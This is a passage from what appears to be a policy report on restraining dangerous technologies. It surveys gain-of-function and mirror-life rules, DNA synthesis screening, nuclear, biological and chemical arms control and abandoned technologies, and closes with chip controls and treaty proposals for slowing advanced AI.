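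After that the government mostly relied on its power as a funder. In October 2014, following accidents at federal laboratories, the Obama administration paused funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. A framework for reviewing proposals followed in 2017, and the pause ended that December after a little over three years (Reason, 2025). The Biden administration then wrote a policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025, that would have sent more studies to special review (Science, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). On 5 May President Trump directed officials by executive order to revise or replace the policy within 120 days and to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research in the meantime.

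The replacement arrived almost eleven months late, in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars agencies from funding research that could significantly harm society and that aims at, achieves or substantially risks any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and bringing back an extinct one. A single government-wide body must review any project that might lead to such an outcome before an agency can fund it. Violators can lose their federal funding immediately and their eligibility for new life-science funding for up to five years.

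Earlier policies relied on lists of pathogens, while the new one covers experiments based on what they might lead to, whichever organism they use. This closes an obvious loophole but leaves much more to judgement. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that officials could apply the policy far too loosely or far too strictly. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warns that shutting down such broad categories of research will make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

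The suspensions under the 2025 order give some support to these worries. The Chinese news site Huxiu counts 40 suspended projects in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. They remain on hold under NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, which keeps flagged projects paused until NIH has set its own detailed requirements. The July policy gave funding agencies until mid-November to issue guidance and research institutions until January 2027 to set up review committees.

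Privately funded work is the largest gap in the policy. According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would take new legislation. An institution that receives federal life-science money must report its privately funded gain-of-function work every year, but the government only encourages institutions without such money to set up similar oversight. The system also depends on scientists assessing their own experiments honestly. The review body can verify some of these assessments by auditing up to a quarter of the declarations that a project raises no concern. But scientists will have less reason to volunteer doubts about borderline projects if they come to see the rules as an attack on ordinary research.

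### Mirror life

Scientists are trying to prevent the creation of mirror life, which nobody can yet make. Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands. Natural organisms build their proteins from left-handed components and their DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise molecules largely by their shape, so such a bacterium might evade the defences of people, animals and plants, and multiply unchecked.

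In December 2024, 38 researchers published this warning in Science, with a 299-page technical report. The ability to create mirror life was probably at least a decade away, according to Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024). The researchers, quoted by Common Dreams, say that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The technical report recommended that funders refuse support and scientists pause, according to AAI (2025). The proposal is a moratorium that could become relinquishment.

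Scientists have largely heeded the warning about mirror bacteria. Some researchers had been working towards creating them because they thought these organisms would interact too little with natural life to do harm. Many of them changed their minds after closer discussion and signed the warning, according to *Biological risk from the mirror world*. Scientists writing in Think Global Health say they know of nobody still pursuing mirror life as a long-term goal. They also report that nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar statement after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. Conferences in Paris and Manchester followed, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, according to ECOticias.

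Governments have done less. The US policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms, but only in a one-line footnote to the gain-of-function rules. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that no government has passed a law against the research. Nobody systematically checks whether laboratories are complying, so the evidence that work has stopped is mainly what well-connected scientists have heard.

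The hardest problem is deciding where to stop. Mirror-image proteins and peptides (short chains of amino acids) may make useful drugs, and the researchers behind the warning want that work to continue. That work could also bring a complete mirror organism closer. According to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board noted in March 2026 that laboratories had already built enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material, and that further progress could let a wider range of people try to make an organism. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image molecules, says in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science. He and others consider a broad moratorium on early-stage research premature.

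Zhu's objection applies much more to the early research than to the organism. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, sees no practical benefit in mirror life, so a ban on creating it would sacrifice very little even if the danger is exaggerated. Halting work on mirror molecules, however, could deprive patients of new medicines. NTI proposes that scientists and security experts define in advance which advances would bring a mirror organism within reach. Funders would then have a stopping point that doesn't depend on how alarmed they are at the time.

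### DNA synthesis as a chokepoint

Governments can also let research continue but check who obtains a key ingredient. Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialised companies, which know what sequence was ordered and who ordered it before they ship it. DNA synthesis is therefore a chokepoint, a scarce input that others can use to monitor or limit a technology.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on screening these orders. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, suppliers must submit every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, to a screener verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The screener looks for DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and the supplier confirms who the customer is. Screeners report flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI, and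 suppliers report concerns they can't resolve. Suppliers must keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test both suppliers and screeners; before the policy, suppliers mostly vouched for their own compliance.

The new policy requires anyone who receives federal life-science funding to buy DNA only from suppliers that meet the standard. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that private laboratories, companies and individuals without that funding can still buy from anyone. A supplier that serves both groups may screen all orders, but one with no federally funded customers has little reason to pay for screening.

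The United States has been slow to develop its policy on nucleic acid screening. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) begins its account of federal guidance with a voluntary code from 2010. In 2024 the Biden administration made screening a condition of federal research money, but Trump's May 2025 order made that requirement uncertain, and the replacement came 15 months after its deadline. Under the replacement, federally funded researchers will not have to use approved suppliers for DNA until 13 July 2027, or for synthesis machines until 11 October 2027, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*.

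Many companies screen voluntarily. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) describes a shared protocol that members of an industry consortium promise to follow, and several free screening tools. Many firms want the government to require screening, partly because suppliers that screen have to compete with others that avoid the expense. By mid-2026, no country had passed a law requiring suppliers to screen, according to the newsletter The Counterfactual. California's requirement applied only to its state university system.

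Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole American market. The Senate bill would give the Commerce Department a year to write rules for everyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or the machines that produce it (ARI, 2026). The House version, introduced on 31 August 2026, is still in committee. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and NTI wants the next Congress to pass a combined bill. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to American customers.

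Benchtop synthesis machines weaken the chokepoint because they print DNA inside the laboratory, so no outside supplier inspects each order. The new policy requires new machines to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, is concerned about the many machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back but doesn't require it. The report also notes that the government has given NIST a great deal of work without securing the money for it.

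How well screening works matters as much as how many suppliers do it. AI-designed sequences have exposed gaps in screening, and NTI wants Congress to authorise tests using such sequences. In the MIT study that Amodei cites, nearly every supplier filled the dangerous order. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants 90 per cent of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030, and more than 80 per cent to screen both orders and customers. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), which sets out these targets, adds the condition that legitimate customers can still obtain genetic material cheaply and easily.

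### Why some restraints held

Several conditions might explain why some of these efforts went better than others.

| | Who could do the work | Main source of money | Commercial demand | Scientists' view of the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recombinant DNA, 1974** | A small number of laboratories | Mostly public | Only beginning | Serious enough to pause |
| **Heritable editing** | Many laboratories working with fertility clinics | Increasingly private | Small, because embryo testing exists | Widely accepted |
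| **Gain-of-function** | Specialised laboratories | Largely public | Weak | Disputed |
| **Mirror life** | Nobody yet | Little of any kind | None for the organism | Widely accepted, though some doubt it is near |

Restraint is clearly easier when few laboratories are capable of the work. In 1974 many of the leading recombinant DNA researchers could meet in one conference hall, and they knew one another's work. Heritable editing needs much more common skills, and one determined scientist was enough to break the norm. This fits the unilateralist's curse, in which the chance that someone goes ahead alone rises with the number of people able to do so.

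Governments can quickly stop publicly funded research by suspending the money, as they did with gain-of-function research. They can lift a suspension just as quickly, and the rules on funding gain-of-function work have changed in each of the last four presidential terms. Suspending public money also doesn't stop Preventive, which has private investors.

Commercial demand is harder to separate from scientific opinion. The biotechnology company Genentech was founded in 1976, and its scientists helped to make human insulin in bacteria in 1978, the year NIH began to relax its guidelines. Money may have hastened the change, but so did growing evidence that the work was safe. Comparing mirror life with gain-of-function research is a little more informative, because neither has had much of a market. Researchers who might have built mirror bacteria signed the warning against them, whereas many microbiologists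 see the gain-of-function rules as a threat to useful work. Agreement among the scientists involved seems to matter a good deal, although they reach it more easily when they have little to lose.

Substitutes reduce what people give up by forgoing a technology. Embryo testing achieves most of what parents would want from embryo editing, and chemists can make mirror-image drug molecules without a mirror bacterium. Some gain-of-function researchers say they have no equally good way to learn what they need to know, which would help explain why they resist restrictions more strongly.

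Nobody can say how much each condition contributes, because there are so few cases and the conditions so often occur together. The successful halts also required little sacrifice. Recombinant DNA researchers waited seven months, and mirror-life researchers gave up something that none of them could yet do. DNA synthesis is the one case here with a large established market, and nobody has seriously proposed closing it. Many companies support screening because it requires them to refuse only a small number of orders.

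## Restraint by governments, and what the historical record shows

Governments have had a harder task than the biologists did, because they have tried to hold back weapons that they or their rivals badly wanted. Scientists were the first to try to hold back nuclear weapons, before any government took much interest in them.

### Secrecy about fission

Leo Szilard had worried about nuclear explosives since the early 1930s. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard suggested in 1935 that physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought a chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms Szilard had in mind at the time.

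In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. Whether a chain reaction could follow depended on how many new neutrons each split released. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

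By mid-March, teams at Columbia and in Paris had found that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a proposal to the Paris team, led by Frédéric Joliot. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who discovered what first, but the journals would not print them. Manuscripts would circulate among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

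Joliot, who believed in open science, refused. His team found it hard to believe that everyone would keep a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. The team also needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power, and expected copies of the papers to reach Germany anyway. An inaccurate press report had persuaded them that Americans had already announced the main result. On 7 April they sent a paper for publication, reporting that each split nucleus released three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). After reading it, scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

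Secrecy worked better in 1940, after war had changed physicists' minds about it. The American government left decisions about publication to them. Szilard held back his calculations for a reactor, and Louis Turner at Princeton held back a paper predicting that a reactor could make a new element, later named plutonium, that would also split. In June, two Berkeley physicists, who had not seen the connection, published the first step of Turner's process. Their colleagues protested, and within weeks a committee organised by the physicist Gregory Breit was vetting every American paper on fission. When chemists at the University of California discovered plutonium that December, the details stayed unpublished until after the war, according to a book review in Inference.

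The most debated secret concerned graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In 1940 Fermi measured carbon's absorption at 3.0 millibarns (a unit of how readily a nucleus captures a neutron), which was encouragingly low. A senior colleague persuaded him not to publish. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg got 7.5, close to the 7.8 that a German colleague had calculated as the maximum for a working reactor. Germany gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

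This now looks doubtful. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) shows that Bothe's graphite really was too impure. Its impurities were equivalent to about 6.6 parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons, compared with 1.4 to 3.4 in the American samples. Fermi's reactor worked because an oil company in Pennsylvania had unusually pure petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite. Germany had lost its American coke imports in January 1940 and was short of coke even for making steel. Another German physicist noticed the boron within months of Bothe's experiment. In its February 1942 review, the German army acknowledged the impurities but still ruled out graphite because nobody in Germany could make it purer. Fermi's figure might have encouraged the Germans to keep trying, but they would still have lacked the coke they needed.

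The AI safety institute MIRI commissioned Katja Grace to check whether Szilard had reduced the danger, and announced the result in *New report* (2015). According to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, she found limited or ambiguous success at best, although the secrecy campaign probably helped bring about later censorship. Secrecy did little to stop the Soviet Union, which had spies in the Manhattan Project. It even alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed that Americans had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin in 1942 to urge work on a bomb.

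### The Baruch Plan

After the war the United States offered, on conditions, to give up its monopoly on atomic weapons. A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its chief scientific adviser, doubted that inspectors could police national atomic programmes. According to a history from the Y-12 nuclear complex in Tennessee, the committee's report of March 1946 proposed an international authority that would own all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used to make bombs. Any national uranium enrichment plant would then be illegal, whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to guess what it was for.

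The financier Bernard Baruch took the plan to the United Nations that June. He added penalties for violators and proposed that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto them. Baruch wanted working controls before the United States gave up its bombs. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bombs first. Either order required one side to take the larger risk.

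In late December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The New York Herald Tribune, in a report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, expected Gromyko to oppose them in the Security Council, where he had a veto. The US Department of Energy describes the plan as "a dead letter by early 1947".

It is unclear whether better terms would have helped. Papers from Stalin's archive, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that a scientific adviser complained in October 1946 that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose any checking. Stalin then approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. But he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi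 and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The American government had also lost hope by mid-1946.

Zaidi and Dafoe also find the episode somewhat encouraging, because influential people in the only country with the bomb seriously considered handing the technology to an international body, an idea that would normally have sounded naive. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing strong conclusions from the outcome, since this is one case and a single large shock could have changed the result.

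### The non-proliferation system

Governments later accepted a more limited agreement, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, while the other members promised not to acquire any. In return, those members got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate disarmament. According to one study in Hatz's review, the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other, because both then gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

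Nuclear non-proliferation depends above all on controlling fissile material. Enriching uranium or making plutonium takes large, expensive plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for a bomb. Its inspectors compare a country's records with the material they find. Supplier countries also restrict exports of sensitive equipment. They began to coordinate these restrictions after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

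Inspectors can miss what a government does not declare. Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme while the IAEA was visiting its declared sites, and the full extent emerged only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then gained wider rights of access in countries that agree to them.

Governments have also tried to reduce other countries' desire for nuclear weapons. American promises of protection gave West Germany and South Korea less reason to build them, and in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea to drop a secret programme by putting that protection in doubt. Sanctions penalise countries that continue their weapons programmes. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 after years of sanctions and months of secret talks, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty that year and tested a bomb in 2006.

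Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog, counts about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. Ten states have built a bomb: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. On Maas's count, about 21 to 28 programmes therefore stopped short of a weapon or never properly started. South Africa later dismantled its weapons, leaving nine nuclear-armed states.

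That number is impressive, but "considered" covers anything from a few studies to Sweden's serious research programme. Governments also had their own reasons to stop, such as cost or a change of regime. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a forum post, offers a rough judgement that protest had only a 1 to 15 per cent influence on Sweden's decision in the late 1960s. Better evidence that the system mattered is that far fewer countries got the bomb than expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have it by the 1970s. The treaty did much less to limit the countries that already had the bomb. Their stockpiles kept growing until 1986, when the world had about 70,000 warheads.

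### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. It has no system for verifying that its parties comply. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the accused government may have a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. From the early 1970s it built up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign experts argued about the cause for years. In 1992, after a senior scientist had defected and the Soviet Union had collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military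 was responsible. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, calls the programme the best example that comes to mind of a government secretly doing what most people consider unethical.

Checking compliance would have been hard in any case, because the equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and a small sample can become a large stock within weeks. Negotiators spent the late 1990s on an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets.

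The convention still had some effect. No government now openly claims a right to germ weapons, and a programme that has to stay hidden cannot be used to threaten anyone. But a country like the United States gave up little by joining, since it had already abandoned germ weapons and had nuclear weapons instead. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, but it still wanted germ weapons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Members declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors watch. Inspectors also visit commercial plants that handle certain chemicals, and any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, although none ever has. Destroying the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents that members declared took far longer than the planned ten years, but the United States eliminated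 the last of them in July 2023.

Breaches of the Chemical Weapons Convention have involved chemicals that governments had not declared. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. International investigators later held its government responsible for another sarin attack, in 2017. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in September 2017. Less than six months later, someone poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies responsibility.

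Inspection has therefore worked much better for quantities measured in tonnes than in grams. That is a reasonable result for chemical weapons, because an army needs tonnes of them, but it would be a poor one for an engineered germ, since a single vial could start an epidemic.

### Surveys of technologies left unbuilt

Weapons treaties are an unusual sample, so some researchers have searched for restraint more widely. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need investigation. He gives each a subjective rating for the strength of the restraint and for how well it might transfer to AI. The cases he describes in Verfassungsblog include long delays with very different causes:

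| Cause of delay | Maas's example | Deliberate? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody saw the opportunity | The flying shuttle, which made weaving faster, appeared in 1733 after some 5,000 years of weaving | No |
| Uncertainty about the law | English investors avoided mechanical sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them | No |
| Local taste | American drivers came to prefer petrol cars to electric ones | No |
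| Government policy | Tokugawa Japan restricted firearms for about 250 years | Yes |
| Political infighting | India's nuclear weapons and the first Soviet long-range missiles | Mostly not |
| Earlier technical choices | Funding and hardware suited other kinds of AI better than neural networks | No |

Maas also lists technologies that governments abandoned after planning or starting them. Treaties ended American weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The Soviet leadership cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. Cost and safety fears ended work on nuclear-powered aircraft.

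Grace has a narrower list of valuable technologies that she thinks people slowed because of safety or ethics. It includes nuclear energy, fracking, human cloning, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and recreational drugs. In her most striking example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She concludes that people commonly slow technology out of caution, even when the caution is probably excessive.

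AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, followed it with the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for people who could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of the harm to others. Only three cases in its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* have been fully investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Korzekwa estimates the possible benefit of geoengineering at $1–10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1–10 billion. Infecting volunteers might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives.

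In these cases, social norms held people back most effectively when regulators could enforce them. Korzekwa points out that regulators take the blame for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good, so they tend to refuse. Small scientific communities also had a lot of influence. Climate scientists largely avoided geoengineering until 2006, when a prominent colleague, Paul Crutzen, published a paper on it. Within two years the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold.

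Korzekwa himself acknowledges that the argument is weakest on whether anyone was really tempted. A faster vaccine would have been enormously valuable to the world, but Pfizer could not have captured most of that value, so passing it up did not show much restraint.

### What the surveys can and cannot count

Lists like these can overcount or undercount restraint, but Maas worries mainly about undercounting. People remember the weapons that were built, while plans that were never carried out end up in footnotes or leave no record. When historians find an abandoned project, they may assume that it could never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it.

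It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and count every cancelled project as restraint, which would make restraint look common and easy. Engineers drop most ideas because they are expensive or work badly, and a government that cancels such a project may well mention its dangers too. The lists also leave out the dangerous technologies that nobody managed to hold back, so a total of 160 cases doesn't give a success rate. The nuclear figures are more informative because they include the programmes that ended in a bomb.

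One way to sort the cases is to ask whether people would have built the technology without the restraint.

Tokugawa Japan is a partial example of a government slowing a dangerous technology. The Japanese had made and used guns in large numbers during their civil wars, and rival lords might well have kept improving them if the shoguns had not controlled the gunmakers. But the shoguns had also ended the wars, so demand would have fallen anyway. Guns also did not disappear, because many villagers kept them to protect their crops. The controls probably slowed the improvement of firearms, but their effect is hard to separate from that of two centuries of peace.

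Early electric cars are not an example of restraint, because nobody held them back as a precaution. They had about as much of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, and Maas attributes their decline to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. Their batteries also gave them a short range, while petrol cars became much cheaper and, from 1912, no longer needed cranking by hand.

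Radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, are probably not an example of restraint either. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned them, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty failed. The material was dangerous to handle, decayed in storage, and could make ground impassable for the attacker's own troops. Governments that had nuclear bombs also had little need for radiological weapons.

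Supersonic airliners are a mixed case. In 1971 the US Congress stopped funding Boeing's design, partly because of worries about noise and the environment, and in 1973 regulators banned civilian supersonic flights over American land. These decisions removed a large part of the market. Concorde could still cross the Atlantic at full speed, but it burned so much fuel per passenger that only two airlines bought it. The Soviet Union flew its own supersonic airliner over land but withdrew it from passenger service after 55 flights. A few more supersonic aircraft might have flown without the American restrictions, but probably not a large fleet.

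The test is flawed because restraint can itself make a technology expensive. Nuclear power plants were getting cheaper as countries built more of them until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to push costs up. Korzekwa estimates that safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build. Because fewer plants were built, engineers also had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Someone who looked only at today's prices might conclude that nuclear power was simply uneconomic. Geoengineering has a similar problem, since opponents object that nobody has shown it to be safe but also oppose the experiments that could show it.

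### Conditions that favoured restraint

Some conditions recur in the cases where restraint lasted. The ratings for synthetic biology and AI are rough and describe each field as a whole.

| Condition | Where it helped | Synthetic biology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Few actors** | Nuclear weapons, which only states could afford | No; many laboratories have the skills | Partly; few companies can train the most capable models, but many can run or adapt models |
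| **Visible facilities** | Enrichment plants, chemical weapons depots | No; the work fits in an ordinary laboratory | Partly; data centres are large, but their purpose is hard to see |
| **Scarce inputs** | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Partly; companies can screen DNA orders, but benchtop machines weaken the check | Partly; advanced chips are scarce, but trained models are easy to copy |
| **Low military value** | Radiological weapons; germ weapons for the United States | Mostly; germs are hard to aim, though the Soviet Union wanted them | No |
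| **Substitutes** | An ally's protection instead of a national bomb | Often | Partly; narrower systems can do some of the work |
| **Public aversion** | Chemical and biological weapons | Strong for weapons and edited babies, weak for medicines | Mixed; many people want limits, and many use AI daily |

Substitutes also helped the Montreal Protocol phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Scarce inputs look like the most useful condition for restraining AI. Several studies that Hatz reviews propose treating advanced chips somewhat as the IAEA treats uranium, though chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation. An inspector can recognise a half-built reactor, but Korzekwa notes that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

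Maas is cautious about applying his own cases to AI. Past projects were easier to abandon when they needed many years of work with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. He finds these features absent or weaker in AI, which also lacks many of the features that made international weapons bans possible. He still thinks the record of restraint is better than states' narrow interests would predict, and better than many people expected at the time, so he wants to keep restraint available as a backup strategy.

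The amount of failure a society can tolerate matters too. Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, and people still count non-proliferation as a qualified success because no country has used one in war since 1945. Korzekwa points out that most past technologies did harm roughly in proportion to the amount built. If a single AI system could endanger the whole world, rules that worked only as well as those for nuclear power would not be enough.

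## Whether advanced AI can be slowed

AI companies train a model by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips while an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Slowing AI requires limiting something that goes into this process and getting companies and governments to keep to the limit. Over the past year, slowing AI has become technically harder, while political support for it has grown.

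### What goes into AI progress

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three inputs to AI development: algorithms, data and compute (the chips and other infrastructure that do the calculations). Researchers supply the algorithms, and AI systems now do a growing share of the researchers' work.

According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. Together, these gains are equivalent to having about 11 times as much compute each year. If governments froze the amount of compute and nothing else changed, progress would slow severely but not stop, because algorithms would still become 3 times as efficient each year. Over three years, the total gain would be equivalent to 27 times as much compute, instead of about 1,400 times.

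| Input | Who could limit it | How a breach might show |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Governments that host the few suppliers | Missing shipments, heavy power use, satellite images |
| **Algorithms** | Governments, by banning some research | Models that improve without more compute, whistleblowers |
| **Data** | Companies that collect it | Inspectors' checks of training data |
| **Researchers** | Employers and governments | Interviews, experts who drop out of sight |
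| **AI labour** | Companies that run the models, under outside supervision | Logs of what the models work on |

Data is probably the hardest of these to withhold, since public text exists in countless copies and AI systems can generate more.

New algorithms often start with small experiments. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret programme to reach the frontier would eventually need many more chips, which would make it easier to notice.

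The people who do AI research are easier to keep track of. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of them can advance the frontier of AI, and lists 28 ways to check what they and their employers are doing, including rewards for whistleblowers, resident auditors and sting operations. Scher guesses that worldwide research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level if governments made the research a crime.

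AI labour weakens this kind of control. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. If AI systems do most of the research, tracking a few thousand people reveals much less, and copying an AI is far easier than recruiting a scientist. But Scher points out that constantly monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than constantly monitoring a person.

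### Chips as a chokepoint

Chips are easier to control than ideas because so few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A few governments acting together could therefore track every new AI chip or stop production.

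The United States has used this chokepoint against China since October 2022, when it barred sales of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. China seems to be short of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which found 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and attributed about 1.1 million of them, less than 6 per cent, to China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on chips, not money.

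But the controls have not kept Chinese companies far behind the frontier. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the first set of rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Nobody knows how much smaller the gap would be without the controls. President Trump also loosened them in December 2025, when he agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, which is more powerful than the H100, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

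Smugglers get around the rules too. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that they had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. PBS News reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. Smuggling would also make a later treaty harder to enforce. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that smuggled chips may leave no formal records for inspectors to follow.

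Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries' data centres, because export controls have mostly governed where chips go rather than who uses them remotely. For a government that wants to slow AI, this is a smaller problem than smuggling, because the data centre's owner knows the customer and can cut off access.

Controls on new chips don't affect the millions already sold. Epoch AI traced about 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total. It looked for large sites and relied on public sources, so intelligence agencies could presumably do better. Satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous training needs fewer chips, finding hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement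 to fail.

### A draft treaty on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at MIRI, whose leaders expect superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would stop the development of superintelligence until people can build it safely, which they think could take decades.

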